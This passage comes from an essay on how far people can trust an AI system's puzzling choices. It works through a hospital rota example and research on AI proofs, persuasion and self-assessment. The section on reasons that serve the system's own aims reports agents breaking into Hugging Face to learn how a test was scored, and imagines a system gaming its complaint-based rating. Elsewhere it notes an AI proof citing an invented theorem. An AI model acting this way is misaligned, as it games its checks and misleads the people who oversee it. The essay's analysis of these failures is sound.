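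Learning may also be slow for someone who judges similarity well. A user can quickly learn how reliable a system is at narrow, repetitive work, because each check is good evidence about the next case. Checks are weaker evidence in open-ended work, which varies in many more ways. Gans's calculation also assumes that the user always tests the system on the task they are least sure about, which a hospital can't do with real patients.

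### Trusting a system because it did well elsewhere

Suppose the hospital's system has already written excellent software for the billing department. The head nurse hears about this and accepts the system's rotas without looking at them closely. She assumes that because the system is capable overall, it is also good at making rotas, but she has no evidence of that.

This kind of trust is hard to correct because it discourages the checking that would reveal a mistake. If she doesn't examine the rotas, she won't notice most of the bad ones, and each week without an obvious disaster will seem to confirm that the system works. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they used generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey can't show that confidence caused them to think less, and it may have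 been reasonable to check less on easy tasks. But it suggests that people check least where they are most confident, and Vafa and colleagues' examples show how confidence can spread to tasks the model can't do.

### Calling a domain weak because one dislikes the answer

People can also be too quick to find a weakness. Suppose the system's rota means the head nurse has to work the night shift herself to supervise the three new nurses. She doesn't want to, and she says that AI systems are known to be bad at rotas. She might be right, but she wouldn't have brought this up if the system had given her the week off. A doctor has a similar motive to find a weakness when the system contradicts his diagnosis, and so does a manager when it cuts her budget.

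A claim of weakness can be circular even when nobody has a selfish motive. The head nurse uses the same evidence twice when she concludes that the system is bad at rotas because she sees no reason for the night shift, and then dismisses the night shift because the system is bad at rotas.

Counting the same evidence twice can change the estimate a lot. In the earlier example where the head nurse would have understood most of even a strong system's reasons, one puzzling choice left a 0.54 chance that the system was weak and a 0.34 chance that the choice had a good reason. Those figures already account for her puzzlement. If she starts again from 0.54 and counts the same night shift as new evidence, the chance of a good reason falls to 0.14, even though she has learned nothing new.

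Memory makes this worse. If people react to a model's failures more than to its successes, as BERT's predictions suggest, a few bad rotas will affect the head nurse's opinion more than many ordinary ones. Vafa and colleagues used questions with known answers, so it was clear when a model had failed. But the head nurse decides for herself which rotas have failed, and she may include every one she disliked.

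People can also go wrong by choosing the boundaries of the domain after seeing the answer. If the system is good at rotas in general, a critic can still say that it is bad at night shifts, or at night shifts with new staff. KataGo has a real weakness that is just as narrow, so a claim isn't wrong merely because it is narrow. But players can test the claim about KataGo's weakness with rings in new games, while a critic whose domain contains only the disputed choice has no other cases to test.

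A user who trusts too easily accepts bad choices, while one who is too quick to see weakness rejects good ones and may stop using a system that would have helped. Advice to "be more sceptical of AI" reduces the first problem but worsens the second. The head nurse needs evidence about rotas that doesn't depend on whether she likes this one.

### Tests on neighbouring tasks

The most direct way to get such evidence is to give the system similar tasks with known answers. A colleague of the head nurse could invent twenty weeks of staffing rules and nurses' requests that allow only one acceptable rota for each week. Any other rota the system produced would be a mistake, so nobody would have to guess whether it had hidden reasons.

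A test like this can be far more informative than a puzzling choice. Suppose again that the head nurse thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the system is weak at rotas. A strong system would solve 95 percent of the invented weeks and a weak one 30 percent. One failure raises the chance of weakness from 20 to 78 percent, and two failures in two tries raise it to 98 percent. One success lowers it to 7 percent. In the earlier example, where she was likely to miss a strong system's reasons, a puzzling choice lowered the chance of weakness slightly, to 17 percent.

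These figures assume that the invented weeks belong to the same domain as the disputed rota. Llama-2's answers about football players show that two tasks can look almost the same and still differ for the system. It's safest to include some weeks that nearly match the disputed one, perhaps with only the names or the order of the requests changed. If the system solves some versions and fails others, the head nurse learns that it is unreliable on weeks like this, but not that any particular choice is wrong.

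The colleague should choose the weeks before anyone sees how the system does on them. If the head nurse picks them from memory, she will probably choose the kinds of week that went badly. She should also draw up the same rotas herself, without seeing the system's versions, so that her colleague can compare them. If the system solves twelve of the twenty and she solves nine, the system is unreliable, but she has no reason to prefer her own judgement.

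Invented weeks with a single right answer may be easier than real ones. A real rota involves tiredness, friendships and guesses about who will be ill, and there may be no agreed answer. Failure on the invented weeks would therefore be stronger evidence of weakness than success would be of competence on harder ones. The head nurse could also compare outcomes from real rotas, such as sickness and patient harm, but this takes longer, and factors other than the rota affect the results.

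Published benchmark scores are a poor substitute because they cover tasks that someone else chose. It may be more useful to have another AI predict when a system will succeed, and Mineault and colleagues say researchers have made notable progress on this. Such a prediction would not depend on how the head nurse feels about the night shift, but someone would still have to check its accuracy on rotas.

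### Why the evidence expires

All of this evidence is about one version of a system. Mineault and colleagues warned that developers might fix the problem with the chess app before anyone read about it. Some weaknesses have disappeared within months, so by the time the head nurse hears that "AI is bad at rotas", the claim may be out of date.

Suppose last year's trial left her 90 percent sure that the system was weak at rotas, and the supplier has since installed a new version. If she thinks there is an even chance that the update made it strong, she should now be only 45 percent sure that it is weak. If she would miss most of a strong system's reasons, that is too low for her to conclude, when she sees no reason, that there probably isn't a good one. She would need to be 54 percent sure that the system is weak.

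People who avoid a system's weak areas may never notice that it has improved there. In Gans's model, cautious users give the system only the tasks they believe are safe. If an update fixes a problem in an area they avoid, their opinion of that area never changes unless they think they can learn about it from the tasks they still assign. The head nurse who went back to drawing up rotas by hand after the trial may have judged that version correctly, but might never find out if a later one could do the job.

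Gans suggests how users can come to notice improvements. If the system does better than they expected on a task they only just trust it with, they will also expect more of it on similar tasks they don't quite trust it with. The head nurse might see that the system has become better at arranging holiday cover and decide to try it on ordinary rotas again.

His argument about missed improvements assumes that updates never make a system worse at anything. If that were true, only evidence of weakness could become outdated. But updates may make a system worse at some tasks, and a hospital may also change how well the system performs by changing its instructions or the records it can read. The head nurse therefore has to retest the system on the tasks she trusts it with as well as on those she doesn't.

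An update doesn't always remove a weakness. Attempts to repair KataGo failed, for example. If the hospital's system now solves the rotas for all twenty old test weeks, it may have become good at rotas in general, or the supplier may have trained it on those weeks. The head nurse's colleague should keep the test weeks private and write a few new ones each time the system changes.

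## Whether an expert's failure to see a reason can be trusted

The head nurse can retest the system to learn how good it is at making rotas, but this won't show her how reliably she recognises the reasons behind one. Her puzzlement is good evidence that a rota has no good reason behind it only if she usually recognises such reasons when they exist. Someone with twenty years' experience may still not know how often they miss them.

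### What keeps the miss rate low

An expert's failure to see a reason is easier to trust when there are few possible reasons. Kasparov can be sure that a novice has no way out of check because he can try all three that the rules allow: moving the king, blocking the attack or capturing the attacking piece. The head nurse has more possibilities to consider, such as a senior nurse covering from the next ward or everyone else having reached the legal limit on hours, but she can check most of them in an afternoon. An investor who wonders why an aircraft maker bought a hotel chain can't list all the possible reasons, which could involve tax, land, a rival's plans or something no outsider has heard of.

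Quick feedback on past judgements also makes an expert's failure to see a reason more trustworthy. The outcome of one shift is little evidence of whether the rota was sensible, but colleagues can explain their choices. If the head nurse calls a colleague's rota pointless and he then tells her the reason, she learns to look for that kind of reason next time. A manager whose staff never explain their decisions can overlook the same reason for years.

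Training in a domain teaches people the reasons that others have already found. It can also make them reject good ideas too early, as happened to professionals who watched AlphaGo. Without feedback, training may raise people's confidence more than it reduces how often they miss a reason.

The head nurse could measure how often she misses a good reason. A colleague could collect thirty odd-looking but sound decisions from old rotas, remove the reasons, and ask her the point of each. If she fails on three, her miss rate is about 10 percent, though with so few cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent. The colleague should also include some plain mistakes, to see how often she imagines a good reason for them.

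### Forecasts that nobody can judge well

Suppose the hospital's system recommends a new wing with 400 beds, based on its forecast of demand in 2050, and the planning director can see no reason to build more than 300. He then learns that such systems forecast hospital demand no better than people do. He no longer has to presume the system has a good reason for the extra beds, but he is no better at judging its forecast than before.

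Demand in 2050 will depend on migration, new treatments, government policy and other factors nobody can fully list. The director won't find out who was right for more than twenty years. His training covers how hospitals work now, and he may never have seen one of his own long-range forecasts succeed or fail. His puzzlement is therefore almost no evidence that the system lacks a good reason. The same was true of the technician who looked at the nurses' rota.

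### Researchers who judged AI research

People who have spent months on a research question are much better placed to judge work on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

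One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand", which means the reviewer didn't see a reason for them. The other pointed out a specific mistake, which was that the agent had tested a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would. Any reader can confirm that this conclusion doesn't follow, so the criticism doesn't depend much on how often that reviewer misses good reasons.

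The agents' records support the reviewers. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents also ran their drafts through their own AI review tool, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Its reviews included many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, so the experts weren't rejecting work that the AI confidently defended. Kirgis and colleagues caution that the tool might have rejected even a good paper.

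There were only two papers, and nobody has independently established whether they deserved rejection. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But these reviewers did find a few minor results interesting, and they thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, though stronger models have come out since.

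Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues also asked twelve of their coauthors to predict what would happen. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents completed all the engineering, with human help on one software bug. Being able to judge finished work in a field doesn't guarantee good forecasts, even for a week-long experiment.

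### Mathematicians who judged AI proofs

Proofs allow a better test of expert judgement, because a proof is either valid or not and referees who disagree can go back to the disputed line. First Proof tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten such problems to four systems and recruited about thirty specialists to grade the 39 resulting proofs. Each proof had two or three referees, who didn't know which system had written it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof.

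The referees recognised good work that they hadn't expected. All three who graded one proof about a randomly disturbed heat equation rated it essentially flawless, although it took a different route from the human solution and proved a stronger intermediate result. None of the proofs for a geometry problem had diagrams, which specialists in that subject need to follow a construction easily. After working through the notation, the referees still understood and admired one system's unexpected construction from six triangles.

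The referees also missed things. One marked a step in another geometry proof as unclear, but further analysis showed that it followed immediately from a textbook formula. The proof still passed. The organisers had told referees to grade a correct and comprehensible proof no lower than "minor revisions", however badly written it was.

When the referees rejected a proof, they could often point to a definite error. They constructed a counterexample to a claim that one proof depended on. Another proof contained an inequality about rectangles that couldn't hold at every size, since doubling all the lengths multiplied one side of the inequality by 16 and the other by 32. A third relied on a theorem the AI had invented and attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, and all three referees noticed. A counterexample refutes a claim even if the person who finds it is bad at seeing other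 people's reasons.

Many other faults were harder to classify. The AI systems tended to work through routine steps in great detail and then assert that the hardest step followed from "standard arguments". A referee who can't see how it follows has to decide whether the argument is missing or just unfamiliar, and that judgment depends on how often the referee fails to see a valid argument.

Other grading projects give some idea of how reliable such judgements are. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports that judges marked fewer than 3 percent of its AI proofs as uncertain, but their confidence doesn't show that they were right. *QEDBENCH* (2026) assigned each problem to two specialists where possible, with a third to settle disagreements, and told them to give full marks to valid proofs that took an unexpected route. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a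 collection of First Proof gradings that leaves out the proofs on which specialist referees disagreed.

In *QED* (2026), specialists accepted all 17 proofs that an AI checker had already passed. If all 17 are valid, specialists probably fail to accept less than about 16 percent of valid proofs like these. But the main evidence that the proofs are valid comes from the checker and the specialists, who could have overlooked the same errors.

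It is hard to find a clear case of experts rejecting an AI proof that later turned out to be correct. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians who had dismissed AI models as too error-prone and began trying them after the summer of 2025, but they had not rejected a particular proof. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that experts rarely make this mistake. It doesn't satisfy CORNEA very well, because few people keep studying a proof that experts have rejected, so most wrongful rejections would probably go unnoticed.

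Experts may also find AI proofs harder to judge as the mathematics gets more complex. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results they cite. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to the human ones, and were more likely to differ from the human proof when the proposition was complex. Mathematicians have had less practice with unusual proofs, though such proofs aren't necessarily hard to follow.

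As AI systems improve, an expert's failure to see a reason becomes weaker evidence that there isn't one, even if the expert misses good reasons at the same rate. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results of First Proof's third batch, from October 2026. The AI system ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven and another system, MerLean, four. Suppose a referee sees no valid argument in 10 percent of valid proofs and 90 percent of invalid ones. If these scores are typical, a proof in which she sees no valid argument has about a 7 percent chance of being valid if it comes from MerLean, 21 percent if it comes from GPT-6 Astra and 50 percent if it comes from ProofCouncil.

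### Explanations that convince whether or not they are true

Experts can also see a good argument where there is none. After OpenAI published its attempts at the first batch of First Proof problems in February 2026, its chief scientist cited expert feedback that at least six had a high chance of being correct. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one answer the company had been confident about was incorrect. The Harvard Mathematics Department recounts that the organisers found some solutions to that batch nearly impossible to check.

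A convincing style makes this mistake more likely. The mathematician Ken Ono, who helped test an OpenAI model in 2025, told Live Science that, right or wrong, "they will always look convincing".

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations in which AI models and human persuaders tried to change the views of online participants. The experts in the title were the persuaders, and the participants were lay people. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition shifted opinions on policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. The AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

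The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

It's less clear how well AI can persuade a qualified judge. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points versus 7.0), but this doesn't measure how much their knowledge protected them. In Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025), *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, expert debate coaches preferred the arguments and evidence an AI system had put together. Coaches are trained to assess arguments, but they can prefer one for a debate without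 believing it.

Suppose the hospital's system adds an explanation to each rota. This can lower the head nurse's miss rate, m, by pointing out real reasons she had overlooked. It can also lower s, the chance that she sees no reason when there is none, by giving her invented reasons. The table assumes that half the system's choices have good reasons, and that an explanation convinces her in half the cases where she would otherwise have seen no reason.

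| Explanation | m | s | Chance of a good reason if she sees none | Chance of a good reason if she sees one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Convinces her only of real reasons | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Convinces her equally of real and invented reasons | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.62 |

If explanations convince her only of real reasons, both her puzzlement and her approval become more reliable. If they are equally convincing whether or not the reason is real, m and s fall by the same proportion, so her puzzlement is as good a guide as it was without them. But she is puzzled less often, and her approval is much weaker evidence of a good reason. In 1,000 choices she would accept 275 that have no good reason, compared with 50 if the system had explained nothing.

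It would be worse if the system were better at defending its bad choices than its good ones. If its explanations lowered s to 0.2 and left m at 0.2, she would learn nothing from seeing a reason or from failing to see one.

The head nurse can protect herself by writing down her own view of the rota before she reads the explanation, then checking its claims one at a time. Waiting for the explanation's influence to fade is less practical, because she has to approve the rota this week. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they asked participants again five to ten months later.

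### Proofs that are sound even if nobody sees why

In mathematics, a computer can establish that an argument is sound without anyone understanding it. Someone first writes the claim in an exact formal language, such as Lean. The proof is a series of steps, each of which must follow by fixed rules from the axioms or from something already proved. A program called a kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result does not depend on how long the proof is, how strange it looks to mathematicians, or how high a reader's miss rate is.

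Mathematicians used this kind of check long before language models could write proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) mentions the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, and Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. Both checks took a great deal of expert work.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal claim means what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, although in ordinary arithmetic the answer is −1. To catch such a mismatch, a person has to read the formal claim and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

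This kind of checking was available for only some of the results OpenAI released in October 2026. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that 127 of the 372 problems came with code that a computer could check, and that mathematicians may need years to work out what the AI had found. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), notes that OpenAI later withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs.

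Mathematicians can have good reason to believe a result because they have checked it, yet still not see why it is true, which may leave them dissatisfied. An AI system recently found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when certain functions built from polynomials can be reversed. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, one mathematician remarks that the counterexample gives the "how" without the "why", although people can check that it is correct.

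Few other domains allow this, because it requires an exact definition of success and agreed rules for deriving the answer. Software comes closest. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether language models can fix real software problems and prove the fixes correct. But when the model also writes the formal description of what the program should do, a grader still has to judge whether that description matches the problem users reported.

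A computer could check a proof that every rota meeting the hospital's staffing rules for the week puts at least three new nurses together on some night. The head nurse would then have a good reason for that shift, one she might never have found herself. But no such proof could show that the three nurses will cope if two patients deteriorate at once.

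## When a weakness in one skill says little about the whole decision

The head nurse may know that the system is weak at rotas and that she rarely fails to see why a good one makes sense. She can still be wrong about the night shift if the reason for it has little to do with rotas. The system may have worked out from the hospital's admission records that the ward would be almost empty that night, and it may forecast admissions far better than she does.

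### Reasons that come from a stronger skill

Most decisions draw on several skills, which can mislead even a competent judge. Suppose an AI model is rebuilding a clinic's appointment-booking website, and tests show that the model is poor at designing web pages. The clinic's web designer notices that the model has changed the failed-login message. The old message told patients when no account existed for the email address they had entered. The new one says only that the address or the password is wrong, so a patient who has mistyped the address can't tell which to fix. The change is worse page design, and the designer sees no reason for it.

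The reason is a security flaw she hadn't noticed. With the old message, anyone could type in a neighbour's email address and find out whether the neighbour was a patient. The model is good at finding flaws like this, and its weakness in page design doesn't affect whether this one exists.

Suppose that of 1,000 changes to the site, 300 have a good design reason, 100 have a good security reason and 600 have no good reason. The designer misses 10 percent of the design reasons and 90 percent of the security reasons, and she sees no reason for 90 percent of the changes that have none. She is puzzled by 30 + 90 + 540 = 660 changes, of which 120, or 18 percent, have a good reason. If she forgot about security and counted those 100 changes among the pointless ones, she would estimate that share at 5 percent.

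The error is larger where security matters more. If 400 of 1,000 changes to the login pages have a security reason, 300 have a design reason and 300 have none, she is again puzzled by 660, but 59 percent of those now have a good reason. She fails to see a security reason 90 percent of the time whether or not there is one, so her puzzlement is no evidence of whether a change has one.

This objection limits what a test of one skill can show, but it applies much less to a test of the finished product, which covers every skill that went into it. If reviewers had compared whole websites, including their security, and found the model's no better than the designer's, she would have no special reason to expect that the model's change had a justification she couldn't see. If she has only the page-design tests, she should ask which other skills are relevant to the change and show it to someone who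 has them, such as a security specialist, who would probably recognise the reason within a minute.

Strength in one skill also can't make up for weakness in another that the decision depends on. The model might find the flaw and then fix it by removing the error message, so that patients who mistype a password see a blank page. It would have a good reason to change the message but not to remove it. If a sound decision takes two independent skills, and a system gets the first right 95 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, it gets both right only about 29 percent of the time.

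### How finely to divide the domains

The change to the error message could count as page design, security or work on login pages, and the model's record may differ in each. This is an example of the reference-class problem. Any case belongs to many classes with different success rates, and the case alone doesn't determine which rate to use.

How we classify a decision can change whether the system or a person looks more reliable. Suppose that in a trial, 70 percent of the system's rotas were acceptable, compared with 60 percent of the head nurse's. On night shifts with new staff, however, the system got only 20 percent right, while she still got 60 percent right. If the disputed choice is about one of these shifts, the system looks like the better planner when we go by its record on all rotas, but the worse one when we go by its record on night shifts with new staff.

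A domain is a class of tasks within which success on one is good evidence of success on another. A proposed boundary is therefore justified if results carry over well between tasks inside it and less well to tasks outside. Whether they do is a fact about the system that people can test on new cases.

Subject names such as "arithmetic" may not mark the boundaries of a model's abilities. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four small language models on 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. Each model attempted every question ten times without tools, and a question counted as within its ability only if all ten answers were right. The models differed considerably in which questions they could reliably answer, even within arithmetic, so a boundary that fits one model may be wrong for another.

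Statistical patterns can also suggest useless boundaries. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of multiple-choice questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill came from a preference for certain answer letters, mostly in one very small model. When Ali rearranged the options, the pattern followed the letter, not the question. A model may do badly on questions whose answer is C, but that class stops being informative once someone reorders the answers. A useful boundary should still hold after changes that leave the task the same.

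Narrow classes also contain few cases, so four failures in five could be bad luck. A reasonable compromise is to start from the success rate in the wider class and adjust it using the results in the narrow one. If the head nurse treats the system's overall rate of 70 percent as seven successes in ten, then adding one success in five gives 8 out of 15, or 53 percent, which is too close to her own 60 percent to give her much reason to favor either judgment.

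With more cases, her choice of boundary matters less. If the system had got 10 of 50 such night shifts right, the same calculation would give 17 out of 60, or 28 percent. Even if she treated the overall rate as equivalent to thirty cases, the estimate would be only 39 percent, still well below her own. An explanation of why the system should do worse on these shifts could justify a narrow boundary with less data, but explanations can be wrong. KataGo's developer had a plausible explanation for its trouble with rings, yet a program with a different kind of network had the same trouble.

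### Whether the system can correct for its own weaknesses

If the system could tell where it was weak, it could ask for help or use a tool, and the head nurse would see only the corrected choices. The proof in a reader's comment on Arbital that a superintelligence is efficient at every task, meaning that it makes no errors people can predict, depends on this idea. Its two premises were:

1. An AI is never knowingly biased, because it would correct any bias it knew it had.
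2. A superintelligence is, by definition, better than humans at predicting the errors left in its own predictions.

If humans could predict one of its errors, it could predict the error too (premise 2) and would already have corrected it (premise 1), which is a contradiction. (The comment's last line concludes that a superintelligence can't be efficient at any task, but this is clearly a slip.)

Premise 2 is true by definition only of a superintelligence. For current systems it is a factual claim, and it is the premise that most clearly fails. An amateur who knows about KataGo's weakness with rings of stones can predict losses that don't show up in the program's estimates until it is too late.

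Language models also have limited knowledge of their own abilities. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six tests, then checked whether they could. A model's confidence predicted other models' performance about as well as it predicted its own. The models seemed to recognise what is hard for language models in general, but when the researchers removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the link between confidence and success collapsed.

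*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes an experiment in which models could accept or decline nine programming contracts in turn. Each accepted contract earned a dollar if the model succeeded and cost a dollar if it failed, and the researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half. Every model overestimated its chances of success, and none fully corrected this after learning how its earlier attempts had gone. However, the models chose fairly sensibly given their own estimates, so they acted on those estimates as premise 1 requires.

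Letting models delegate work doesn't solve this problem. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models could either solve each of 490 mathematics questions themselves or delegate it, every model kept more questions than it could solve.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates than that of older models. But on GAIA, a test of general assistant work, the recent models were no better at telling their successes from their failures. A system that accurately estimates that it fails on a fifth of its tasks still can't correct those failures if it can't identify them.

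There is some evidence that models have useful knowledge of themselves. Barkan and colleagues found that most of the models tested did better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answers.

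Premise 2 also requires the system to predict its errors better than people who have studied its record can. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models their own measured histories and asked them to predict their behaviour. Their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.19, compared with 0.28 for an outside model that saw the same histories. Both correlations are low, and the outside predictor was not a person, but the result suggests that the useful information was in the record, which people can also study.

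Premise 1 can fail as well. Mineault and colleagues asked a coding agent to build a chess-practice app, which required it to supply three valid positions with a checkmate in one move, but not to play chess. In their example, Claude Code produced an illegal position, with White to move and Black already in check. It had already loaded chess libraries that could have checked its positions, but it kept producing invalid ones without running the check, even after feedback that it had failed.

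If Claude Code couldn't tell that the positions were invalid, it lacked the self-knowledge that premise 2 assumes. If it could tell and carried on anyway, premise 1 was false of it. The example doesn't show which was the case, but Cheng and colleagues looked for this difference in four small models. They gave the models a calculator for arithmetic problems. On 26.5 to 54 percent of the problems, the models used it needlessly or failed to use it when they needed it. The researchers could often detect a signal inside the model that it needed a tool, and most mismatches arose because the model's action didn't follow that signal. Much larger models may do better.

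Partial self-correction would weaken the case against the system less than one might expect. In the earlier example of a weak system and a strong judge, the system had good reasons for 30 percent of its choices. When the judge saw no good reason for a choice, the chance that there was one was 5 percent. If the system instead uses a reliable tool for half its choices, and has good reasons for 95 percent of those, that chance rises to 16 percent. If it uses the tool for nine choices in ten, the chance is 46 percent. The objection is therefore strong only if the system corrects itself almost every time, and a test of its finished work would show whether it does.

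### Random and systematic errors

The proof concerns errors that people can predict. A system may also make errors on one attempt that it doesn't repeat on the next, and these need a different kind of check.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured both kinds by giving models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30. They used a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

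Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. If the right answer is 100, a model that always answers 110 has only bias, while one that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has only variance. Both have an average squared error of 100.

The random share of the models' error was larger when they reasoned longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family of models, the random share fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. The researchers describe that last trend as noisy.

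Critics have disputed what these results mean. The blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that a model could be almost always right and still have a random share near 100 percent, if its few remaining errors were random. A reply from the paper's team accepted some of the criticism and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had studied. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long reasoning may be able to justify more of a question's possible answers than short reasoning can. The scatter would then come from the questions and not the models, but long reasoning would still be a warning sign of inconsistent answers.

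Other studies find both tasks that an agent fails only some of the time and tasks that it fails every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested a GPT-5 agent that operates a computer. It completed about 78 percent of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36 percent on all ten. Its results varied on about 42 percent of tasks, and it failed every time on the other 22 percent. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), repeated runs gave different results on 18 percent of tasks for one model and 46 percent for a version of Claude Sonnet. Even for Sonnet, more than three quarters of the variation in scores across a larger set of tasks came from differences between tasks, not between runs.

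In forecasting, different companies' models often make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, while those between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found the same tendency in rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers had correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 when both came from the same small model, and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. A second AI system's agreement with the first may therefore be weak evidence that the first was right.

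The head nurse can check for a random error by having the system draw up the rota again from the same information. Suppose she starts with a 20 percent chance that there was a good reason for the night shift, a 40 percent chance that it was a random slip and a 40 percent chance that it was a systematic error. The night shift would reappear in 90 percent of new rotas if there was a good reason for it or if it was a systematic error, but in only 20 percent if it was a random slip.

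| | Good reason | Random slip | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new rota | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The choice does not reappear | 5% | 84% | 11% |
| The choice reappears | 29% | 13% | 58% |

If the night shift disappears from the new rota, it was probably a one-off mistake. If it reappears, a good reason becomes more likely, but a systematic error is still twice as likely. She can't distinguish between those two by rerunning the system repeatedly, so she would need to test it on weeks for which the right answer is already known.

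### Reasons that serve only the system's aims

A choice that keeps reappearing may also serve a goal that the head nurse doesn't share. Suppose the supplier trains the system to keep nurses' complaints low, and newly qualified nurses rarely complain. Putting three of them on the hardest shift then improves the system's rating. The system may be very good at finding ways to improve its rating even if it is bad at making safe rotas.

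In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

A reason of this kind isn't a good reason in the sense that matters here, because the person judging the choice doesn't share the aim. The head nurse would therefore still be right that there was no good reason for the night shift, but wrong to conclude that it was just a blunder. If she asked the supplier to train the system further using the same rating, it might only get better at giving bad shifts to people who don't complain.

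She can check which way the puzzling choices lean. Ordinary incompetence should raise the rating about as often as it lowers it. Suppose half the staff rarely complain, and 18 of the 20 shifts that puzzle her went to nurses from that half. If complaints had no effect on the assignments, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 5,000 times. A systematic error could produce the same pattern, such as treating a lack of complaints as a sign that a nurse was coping well. The supplier could train a second copy with a rating that ignores complaints, but give it the same records. If that copy didn't favour the nurses who complain, the rating was probably the cause.

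## How much to defer once the presumption is in doubt

Suppose the head nurse and the system each judge every week whether a proposed rota is safe. She is right 80 percent of the time, the system is right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 weeks they will disagree about 44 times, and she will be right in about 32 of those cases. The system is worse at this task, but it will still be right in more than a quarter of their disagreements. If the two were equally accurate, each would be right in half of them.

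Learning that the system is weak at rotas therefore removes the head nurse's reason for giving its choice extra weight, but it doesn't show that she is right about the night shift. She still has to decide how much weight the system's choice deserves. Philosophers have long debated the same question about deference to human experts. To defer is to adopt another agent's judgement in place of one's own, or to give it extra weight, because that agent is more reliable.

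### Authority for one person, in one domain, at one time

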